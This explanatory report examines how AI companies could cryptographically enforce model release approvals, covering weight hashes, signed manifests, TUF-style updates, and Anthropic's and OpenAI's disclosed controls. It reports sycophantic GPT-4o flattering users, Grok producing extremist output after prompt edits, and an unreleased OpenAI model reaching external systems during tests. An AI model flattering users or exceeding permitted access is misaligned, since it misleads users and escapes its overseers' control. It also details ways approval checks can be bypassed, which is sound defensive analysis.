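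The approvers also have to record the hash of the weights that the server will load. Companies often round a model's weights to save memory when serving it. If rounding turns the toy weights into 12, 8, 30 and 4, the hash becomes 37, so even a server that hasn't been tampered with would fail a comparison with 40. The company needs an approved hash for the rounded version too, and evidence that rounding did not change the model's behavior in any important way.

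Checking only a sample of servers takes less computation but can miss a targeted swap. Suppose a company with thousands of servers checks a random 10% of them every day. If an intruder has replaced the model on 20 servers, the chance that the first day's check misses all of them is about 12% (0.9²⁰). If the intruder has replaced it on only one, perhaps the one that serves a particular customer, the chance of missing it is 90% on the first day and 48% after a week. With hashing on the GPU as fast as Gan and Ghodsi's tests suggest, a company could probably check every server daily.

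### Weights that change during training

These comparisons don't work while a model is training, because the correct weights keep changing. A normal training update might move the toy model's third weight from 30 to 31, which changes the hash from 40 to 43. An intruder who made the same edit would produce the same hash. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that there is no stable reference to compare with.

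One alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor who starts from the same data and settings should get the same weights. This is difficult because training normally involves small random differences. Repeating a whole frontier training run would also be extremely expensive, though an auditor could repeat selected parts.

Another approach is to save a record of every update, including the weights before and after, the data and the random numbers used. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage problems. For a 1 TB model with 100,000 updates, saving one copy of the weights per update would already take 100,000 TB.

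The way engineers work adds to the difficulty. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that training often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record of them all. Because runs are long and expensive, some tools let engineers add new data or code mid-run. Google was exploring whether its existing logs of who read which data could fill in the missing history.

A training system also has to run unapproved weights, since every new model starts that way. A release rule can therefore only confine those weights to certain machines, limit what those machines can reach, and require a signed approval before the weights go anywhere else.

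### Copies outside the system

None of these enforcement points can stop someone from running an unencrypted copy of the weights on their own computer, whether a thief took it or the company published it. Encryption stops only a thief who gets the encrypted file. Unless governments require chips to check for a license, a company can enforce its approval rule only on machines it controls or can verify.

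The company can still make it harder for a readable copy to leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on how fast data can flow out of a Weight Enclave. Their draft doesn't yet specify a speed, but at one megabit per second, a 1 TB model would take about 93 days to copy. The limit holds even if nobody notices the theft, but it depends on the model being much larger than the answers and research results that legitimately need to leave.

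### Who can switch off the check

Somebody has to maintain each enforcement point, and that person may be able to defeat it.

| Enforcement point | Who could let an unapproved model run | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment check | Anyone allowed to use the emergency override, or whoever maintains the checking software | A second approver for overrides, and alerts to a separate team |
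| Key release | Administrators of the key service, or whoever edits the policy | Separate staff for keys, policy and servers |
| Signed code on the chip | Holders of the code-signing keys, or the chip's manufacturer | A threshold rule for signing |
| Hash checks after launch | Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes | An outside checker with its own copy of the list |

Any change to the key-release policy or to the software that checks approvals should therefore require signatures from as many approvers as a change to the list of accepted keys. Otherwise an administrator who can't get a model approved can simply change what counts as approval.

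The AI company still has to trust the chip manufacturer. NVIDIA signs its GPUs' firmware and vouches for the certificates that identify them, and the company's approvers have no say over either. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* similarly notes that users of systems that protect their chats still have to trust the hardware manufacturer. An AI company could reduce this dependence by buying chips from more than one supplier, but it would then have to make the check work equally well on all of them.

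## Updates, system prompts and withdrawn approvals

An enforcement point protects only what the approval covers. If approvers sign a hash of the weights, servers can refuse any other weights, but staff may still be able to change how the product behaves. Approvers also make mistakes, so a company needs a way to withdraw an approval.

### The parts of a deployed system

The weights are one of several parts that shape a chatbot's answers.

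| Part | What it is | Would a check on the original weights catch a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Yes |
| Adapter | A small file of extra numbers that adjusts the weights as the model runs | No |
| Compressed copy | The weights rounded to save memory | Its hash never matches the original's, so it needs its own approval |
| System prompt | The company's standing instructions to the model | No |
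| Safety filters | Separate programs that block some requests and answers | No |
| Tools | Web search and other programs the model can use | No |
| Serving code | Software that assembles the prompt, chooses a model and returns the answer | No |

If an adapter adds 2 to the toy model's third weight, the model behaves as if its weights were 13, 7, 32 and 5, but the weight file still contains 13, 7, 30 and 5 and still hashes to 40. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a server may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while running. They write that current attestation systems can't both attest to such a combination and check each part efficiently.

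A company can cover more of the system by having approvers sign a manifest of all the parts. If the toy weights hash to 40, the system prompt to 21 and the safety filter to 11, the manifest's hash is the remainder when 40 + 2×21 + 3×11 = 115 is divided by 97, which is 18. If an employee edits the prompt so that it hashes to 33, the weights still pass their own check, but the manifest now hashes to 42 and fails. WhatsApp's servers do something similar when they compare system prompts with logged hashes.

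Some influences on a model, such as future search results, can't go in a manifest, even if approvers sign the search tool's code. In July 2025, people who asked the Grok 4 chatbot for its surname sometimes got the answer "MechaHitler". According to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme.

A product may also rely on another company's model. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) describes one such plan. Grok's developer presumably won't receive those models' weights, so it can't hash them. It can approve the use of a supplier's service, but it has to rely on the supplier to announce when the underlying model changes.

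### Grok's system prompt

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

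Babuschkin said this showed the system "working as it should", because xAI let users see the prompt. That visibility did expose the change, but only after one employee, acting alone, had been able to alter a public product's answers.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it on May 14. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, they edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, which xAI attributed to the same change.

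xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the edit unauthorized and made three promises:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

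The statement did not say who made the change or how they avoided the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have stopped the change.

Grok failed again in July, this time because of its serving code. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes how an update late on July 7 brought back old instructions, including that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and repeated extremist views from users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, which described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

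Signed weights would have passed every check in all three cases. If Grok's servers had refused any prompt without a second person's signature, they would probably have blocked the February edit. They might also have blocked the May edit, depending on how the person got around the review. The July failure would have been harder to prevent because the old instructions arrived through code, and a signature on the current prompt file would not have covered them. Approvers would have needed to see the full text the code sent to the model.

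xAI's record on its promise to publish prompts is mixed. It did put them on GitHub, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the July instruction about offending people did not appear in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and suggested making this automatic. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text.

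Since then, xAI seems to have stopped publishing updates to Grok's prompts. In September 2026, SpaceXAI, as the organization is now called, updated other projects on GitHub, but its page listed the prompts as last updated on November 18, 2025. The prompts probably changed during those ten months. Willison had already written in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products.

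Even a current GitHub page would be weak evidence of which system prompt is in use, because nothing ensures that the servers use the published text. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether xAI introduced the review checks it promised.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a different kind of failure because the company had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

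The results of OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

No signature scheme would have prevented this, because the people who made the decision were authorized to make it. The company could have included the testers' doubts in the statement that approvers signed, which might have made the doubts harder to set aside.

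The case also shows the risk of approving parts separately. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem together. A new prompt and a new filter could also cause a problem together, so somebody has to test and approve the combination that users will get.

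OpenAI completed the launch on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The Sunday night edit was a hurried change to the instructions of a product with hundreds of millions of users. On a server, it would have looked much like the May edit at xAI. A good approval rule has to let the Sunday edit through within minutes and still block the xAI edit.

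### How The Update Framework works

Software companies also have to replace bad releases, often on computers they don't control. The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is a specification for doing this safely even if an attacker controls the download server or has stolen some of the keys. Uptane, a standard for updating the software in vehicles, uses TUF's four main roles.

Each role has its own keys, its own threshold and its own signed file, which carries a version number and an expiry date.

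| Role | What it signs | Where its keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys and thresholds for all the roles | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current target lists | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Online, so that software can sign automatically |

The root keys matter most, since their holders can replace all the other keys. A company can keep them offline because it rarely needs them. The timestamp key has to be online, which makes it the easiest to steal, so TUF only lets its holder confirm that a snapshot is current, not approve files.

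If an AI company used TUF for its models, a server would check for a new release like this:

1. The server starts with a root file that someone installed by a trusted route. It looks for newer root files and accepts each one only if enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot, compares its hash with the one in the timestamp file, and makes the same checks.
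4. It does the same for the target list, using the version number in the snapshot.
5. It downloads the model and compares its hash with the one in the target list.

If any check fails, the server abandons the update and reports the problem.

The version numbers protect against someone serving an old release. Suppose target list 7 approved a model with a dangerous flaw, and list 8 replaced that model with a repaired one. An attacker who controls the download server could offer list 7 again, along with the old snapshot and timestamp. The signatures would be genuine, but a server that has already downloaded the newer files will detect that the version numbers have gone down.

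A newly installed server has never received list 8, so it has to rely on expiry dates. If timestamps expire after one day, an attacker can pass off the old list as current for at most a day. Expiry also reveals when an attacker is withholding new files, which TUF calls a freeze attack. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining lists that were never current at the same time.

### Which parts suit AI models

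Most of this carries over well to AI models. TUF works the same way whatever a file contains, so a target list can cover weights, adapters, filters and prompts. The list can also include information about each file, such as its approved uses. Release approvers could hold the targets keys, with a ceremony reserved for the root keys.

The main gap is that TUF governs only what a machine installs, not what it is already running. When a timestamp expires and the machine can't get a new one, TUF stops the update and leaves the next decision to the software that uses TUF. A laptop should usually keep running its old programs, but the right choice for an AI server is less obvious. If the server keeps running, an attacker can keep a withdrawn model in use by blocking notice of the withdrawal. If it shuts down, a fault in the timestamp service can take the whole product offline.

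A longer expiry period gives engineers more time to repair a broken timestamp service, but it also lets a server that an attacker has cut off from new timestamps run a withdrawn model for longer. If software signs a new timestamp every hour, each one lasts two days, and servers shut down when it expires, both periods are almost two days.

TUF treats a stolen timestamp key as a minimal risk to users, which is reasonable for ordinary software. The risk is higher for a company trying to withdraw a dangerous model, because a thief who also controlled the download server could make an old snapshot look current until it expired. Snapshots and target lists for AI models should therefore expire within weeks rather than years.

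### Revocation, rotation and rollback

A signature never stops being mathematically valid, so approvers withdraw a model by signing a new target list that leaves it out. The withdrawal reaches each server when it receives the new list or when the old one expires. Servers also have to check the model they are running against the latest list, since otherwise the withdrawal affects only future downloads.

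Revoking a key requires a new root file that no longer lists it. If the signature threshold rises from two to three, for example, TUF's specification requires the new file to be signed by at least two of the keys listed in the old file and three of those listed in the new one. A server that has been switched off for a year can catch up by checking each root file it missed against the one before.

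Companies can rotate keys in the same way when a holder leaves or an algorithm becomes unsafe. Removing a targets key may leave the current target list with too few valid signatures, so approvers should sign the list again as part of the change.

This procedure works as long as the thieves have fewer root keys than the threshold. If they have enough to meet it, the company has to replace the root file on every machine through some other channel. TUF's specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

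Deliberately returning to an older model resembles the rollback attack that TUF is designed to stop. TUF still permits this because it compares the version numbers of lists, not of models, so a company can sign list 9 and have it approve the model from list 7. Under such a system, OpenAI would have needed new signatures to restore the earlier GPT-4o, unless its approvers had signed a fallback in advance.

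A signed withdrawal can warn people who have downloaded an open model, but it can't recall their copies. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator named Roetzer making this point about GPT-4o. OpenAI could replace that model only because everyone used it through OpenAI's servers.

Revoking the key that signed an open model could make matters worse, because people who kept using the model would lose a way to tell the genuine files from altered ones. Unless someone has stolen the key, it would be better to withdraw the approval and keep the key valid.

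### How often to ask for approval

If approvers sign the hash of every part, any edit to a prompt needs new signatures. If a company makes 20 small changes a day and three approvers each spend ten minutes on every change, they spend a combined ten hours a day on reviews. Urgent fixes would have to wait for all three to respond, and the approvers may stop reading the requests carefully when there are so many.

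The company could instead approve a model for use with any prompt that its product team writes. This would remove the delay but also most of the control. If the xAI employee who made the February edit had belonged to such a team, the edit would have been authorized.

One published compromise is delegation in The Update Framework (TUF). The holders of the targets keys can let another group sign for certain files only, with its own keys and threshold. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the target list specifies which files each group may sign for. For example, a company could require three release approvers for new weights but only two members of the product team for a prompt. The release approvers can cancel the delegation by signing a new target list that omits it.

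OpenAI's account of its review process describes another kind of tier. Its models went through safety tests before deployment, but only those that might be at the frontier were tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but it depends on people putting each update in the right tier. OpenAI expected the sycophantic update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it proactively. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The length of a change is also a poor guide to its tier, since the February edit to Grok was only one instruction.

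Emergencies need a faster route. Google's override for ordinary software lets a developer act first and justify it in writing. TUF's expiry dates could limit how long an exception lasts, although TUF has no emergency mode. For example, one person could sign an emergency prompt that expires after 48 hours unless the usual approvers also sign it. Forty-eight hours would have been about long enough for OpenAI's Sunday night fix, which was needed only until the rollback finished.

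An emergency approval can still cause harm before its time limit expires, and Grok's July failure lasted only 16 hours. A company could reduce the risk by allowing emergency approvals only for changes that restrict the system, such as turning off a tool or going back to a version that approvers still consider safe. This rule is harder to apply to prompts because a restriction can itself be harmful, as with the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. A second person should probably read an emergency prompt before it goes live, even if there is no time for a full review.

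## Approval rules AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail their technical controls on which employees can access a model's weights. Their published material on releases mostly covers which executives and committees decide whether to release a model, with little on how a server would verify their decision.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted companies to apply this rule to all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, so it would cover release systems as well as stored weights.

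Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company had built by May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against the theft of weights and the use of its models to make weapons. An employee who needs access to weights has to:

1. Log in with a physical security key.
2. Enter a justification.
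3. Get approval from a second person at the time of the request.

The access then expires automatically, so an attacker who takes over one employee's account can't easily reach the weights, and security staff have fewer open accounts to watch.

This rule approves a person's access, not a model. Suppose the second person approves four hours' access for an engineer to repair a server that holds the toy model. The approval doesn't specify the model's hash, 40, or whether customers may use the model. If the engineer replaced the weights with the altered version, which hashes to 43, the access rule would have no approved hash to compare it with.

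Anthropic requires a digital signature on every change to its most sensitive code repositories. Some changes there also need extra reviews, and designated teams are responsible for critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic's build system also verifies signatures, using the SLSA framework. A signature on a code change doesn't show that anyone approved a model, but these measures would support a release rule, because anyone trying to remove an approval check from the servers would have to get the change past reviewers.

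The closest thing to a release rule in Anthropic's report is a requirement that partners hosting its models have "access approval controls for model deployments", among other safeguards. Anthropic doesn't explain who gives this approval or how the partner's machines check it. In May 2025, it also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, so some still existed then.

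### Insiders outside the standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "basic" insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target the company, insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated" insiders.

Anthropic uses "sophisticated" for any insider, regardless of skill, who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. Two-party control is meant for people who can request access, but the standard does not cover any of them.

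The control still makes theft harder for a dishonest employee, who has to deceive or recruit a colleague. But Anthropic has not promised that the control would stop such a person.

Anthropic's safety policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until a revision on May 14, 2025, which is recorded in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it extended the exclusion to a large group of employees in the same month that the company activated the standard.

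### The dispute over cloud providers

Critics have accused Anthropic of failing to meet even the narrower standard. Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critics argue that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to open a machine running Claude and extract the weights. Since the standard covers corporate espionage teams, Anthropic would be in breach even if nobody tried this.

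Anthropic staff replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and that the May 2025 revision puts this sort of attack out of scope. They also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. Other defenders noted that Amazon designed its servers so that even its most privileged staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside review found no gaps in this design.

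The critics answered that Amazon's employees are not Anthropic's insiders. The standard's wording supports them, since the footnote defining the excluded insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". One Anthropic participant said he had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorized access to the weights, and that he would push for clearer wording. His reading doesn't help Anthropic much, because a data center manager without authorized access would then be an attacker the company had promised to stop.

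The critics seem to be right about what Anthropic promised. It is less clear whether a cloud company could take the weights. The concern is reasonable because chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models, but neither side offered a demonstration. The critics thought an attempt was unlikely and did not consider the hosting arrangement especially reckless. They cared more about whether Anthropic meant what its policy said.

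Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The same difficulty applies to release rules, because when a model runs on a partner's machines, the partner's administrators may be able to bypass an approval check that Anthropic's own staff can't.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system for the company's research supercomputers. An internal service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it.

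OpenAI also built GPT-4 into the service. When employees search for something they need, the model suggests a role that gives access to it, so that they don't request a much broader one. People check the suggestion because the model may propose the wrong role.

AccessManager's policies can be strict or flexible, so the protection depends on who writes them. OpenAI doesn't say who that is, how many approvals a request for weights needs, or whether an administrator could lower the number. It does say research sometimes requires exceptions, and that other safeguards compensate for them.

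OpenAI requires several people to approve code changes to the software that runs its supercomputers before those changes reach what it calls the "deployment branch". This is not a rule for releasing models. OpenAI gives "unauthorized release" as one reason for protecting unreleased model weights, and its main defenses against this are limits on who can access the files and where the network can send them.

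By May 2026, the publicly disclosed approach had changed little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

These protections don't control what a model does once someone has permission to run it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. A rule requiring approval only before public release would not have applied to that model. In August, OpenAI said it was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems, and it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

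### Who decides on a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. This committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

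Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board.

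| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else has a formal say | Board committee, which can delay a major release | Board and Trust, which must both approve some Risk Reports |

Anthropic's board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report when the company's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. The rule is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

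Safety advisers at OpenAI and Anthropic have no veto. Both companies leave the final decision to executives, who may also be able to override technical controls.

### Approving a report instead of a version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the company's policy doesn't define which ones are relevant. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every new model, though it publishes a separate risk analysis if a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. When Anthropic starts using a new model internally between two reports, it may not explain the decision publicly until the next report.

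This schedule fits poorly with signatures on hashes. A Risk Report can cover several models, and its approvers judge the company's overall level of risk, but a server that checks approvals needs a decision about each version. Anthropic could list the hashes of the covered models in each report and have the two executives sign the list. Models released between reports would need separate signatures.

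OpenAI's process would be easier to adapt. The company says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. If the people who approved the release signed this document together with the model's hash, OpenAI would have most of a release authorization. Approvers could also use the listed conditions to decide when to withdraw the authorization.

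Approvers at either company can judge only the uses that someone describes to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models in its February 2026 risk assessment. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic fixed the problem the day it confirmed it. Two-party control did not prevent the misuse because the contractors did not need access to the weights. A rule requiring separate approval for each audience might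 have drawn attention to the missing filters, provided the contractor platform's servers checked for that approval.

### Whether the policies would ever forbid a release

A signature can enforce a lax decision as well as a strict one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with one that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

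Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the industry unilaterally.

Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about model releases. In his view, Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges for itself whether it is good.

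That criticism is a little too harsh, because required approval by the board and the Trust is a real constraint where it applies, and Anthropic also plans outside reviews of some reports. But the criticism matters for a signing scheme, because if the policy doesn't say when approvers must refuse, their signatures show only that they were willing to go ahead.

### No public sign of a signed decision

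Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that a release decision takes the form of a cryptographic signature, or that its servers reject models without one. OpenAI's framework describes approval for access to weights and a written justification for release, but no technical link between that justification and the servers.

Either company might have such a system without disclosing it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details of current protections to avoid helping attackers, and OpenAI withholds how it detects intrusions. But a company could disclose that every release needs three signatures without helping attackers much. For comparison, IANA publishes the whole script for using the internet's root key.

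Less information is available about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the policies of all three cover security for weights, conditions for halting a deployment, and accountability. Signed release approval is not among the nine elements METR lists, but a list of common elements would leave out a measure that only one company used. Google knows how to build the technical part of such a system, since its servers already block ordinary software that fails a deployment check.

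### What the standards ask for

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state hackers, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same hackers, in their top-priority operations |

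RAND's level 3 covers threats from insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 excludes insiders who can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's level 4 for more dangerous models, such as AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its weights from theft and don't cover how it decides on a release. A company could reach level 5 and still let one executive approve a release by email.

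The draft standard for level 5, by Thiergart and colleagues, comes closer to a release rule. It builds on NIST control AC-3(2), which requires two authorized people to approve sensitive actions. NIST suggests rotating these people to reduce the opportunity for collusion, and warns about requiring two approvals when safety depends on an immediate response.

The draft lets each company decide which actions need two people, but emphasizes those involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of five levels. The clearance process includes interviews with candidates and their references. Once cleared, custodians accept intensive monitoring at work and some restrictions after they leave. Two authorized people must be present at all times in the rooms where staff handle the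 protected models.

Thiergart and colleagues want two custodians partly because they doubt that a private company can vet one person well enough to guard against a foreign intelligence service. They leave open whether companies will need government help with vetting. A second custodian would help only if the same service hadn't recruited both.

Anthropic's two-party control resembles this rule, but the company hasn't said that the second person needs any special clearance. OpenAI says only that authorized personnel make the decision. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, but it includes a note that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

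Even this draft doesn't require signatures. A company may enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by using a "multi-party authorization workflow". A workflow whose settings an administrator can change seems too weak for a standard meant to resist the world's best hackers. The draft is version 0.1, so a later version could require the approvers' own signatures.

The draft also doesn't say whether releasing a model counts as an operation on its weights. Copying weights to the servers that customers use presumably counts, but changing a setting to give a million more customers access to a model already on those servers might not, even though that could matter more for safety.

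In their report for IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne call for an independent check of the deployed weights and approval by more than one person before any model goes into production. They also want logs to record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave.

Anthropic and OpenAI already involve several people in major decisions and publish test results with new models. Neither has described an independent check that the model on its servers is the one its executives approved. After an update like the one that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, investigators could use the statement of intended behavior to compare what users got with what the approvers had expected.

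Banerjee and Aarne don't specify how many people should approve a deployment, which jobs they should hold or whether they should sign with their own keys. They propose that NIST write voluntary security guidance for AI developers, which could fill in these details.

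## What past software compromises show about signing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough about its release system for outsiders to test it. Better evidence on how signing fails comes from ordinary software, where investigators have examined several large attacks in detail. In all four of the best-known recent cases, the attack succeeded even though the signatures passed every check.

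### SolarWinds: altered before signing

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many US government agencies used to monitor their networks. Customers trusted Orion's updates because they came from SolarWinds and carried its signature. In 2020, some of those updates contained a backdoor that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had inserted. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the file containing the backdoor was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate.

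The intruders changed SolarWinds' product just before it was signed, while an automated system was turning source code into a finished program. According to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they may have copied some of the stored source code but did not modify it, so a reviewer who read every line would have found nothing wrong. They had been inside the company's systems for at least nine months before they tried a test run in October 2019. SolarWinds released updates containing a backdoor between March and June 2020.

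The US government's audit office, GAO, reports in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised SolarWinds update. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers then hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection. The victims included nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

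SolarWinds learned of the backdoor from the security company FireEye, which detected an intruder in its own network in November 2020 and traced the problem to Orion. By then, eight months had passed since the first bad update.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results before release, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. The company's *Secure by Design* says that no single person has access to all three environments, and that developers have "zero control" over how the company validates what they build. Its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* adds that each step produces a signed record, which the company verifies before release.

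A model release has the same weak point. If someone alters the toy model before anyone records its hash, the approvers receive a file that hashes to 43 and sign 43. If evaluators record the hash of the weights they tested and approvers sign only that hash, they will catch any change made after testing. They will catch an earlier change only if the tests happen to reveal it.

### Storm-0558: a stolen key

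When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a signed token, and its mail servers give access to anyone who presents a valid one. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens.

The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), from a US government panel that investigated major incidents. The hackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, including the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

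Two faults made the stolen key more powerful than it should have been. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand, but Microsoft stopped doing so in 2021 after the process led to a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. Microsoft also intended this key only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw led business and government mail systems to accept it too. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, and that without the flaw no government department would have lost any email.

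State Department analysts noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, through "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert they had written to detect unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive license, and few if any of the other victims had one. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realize that somebody had its key.

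Revoking the key helped investigators find victims. Microsoft's own systems had stopped signing with it, so any token that carried its signature had to be a forgery, and investigators could search for those tokens.

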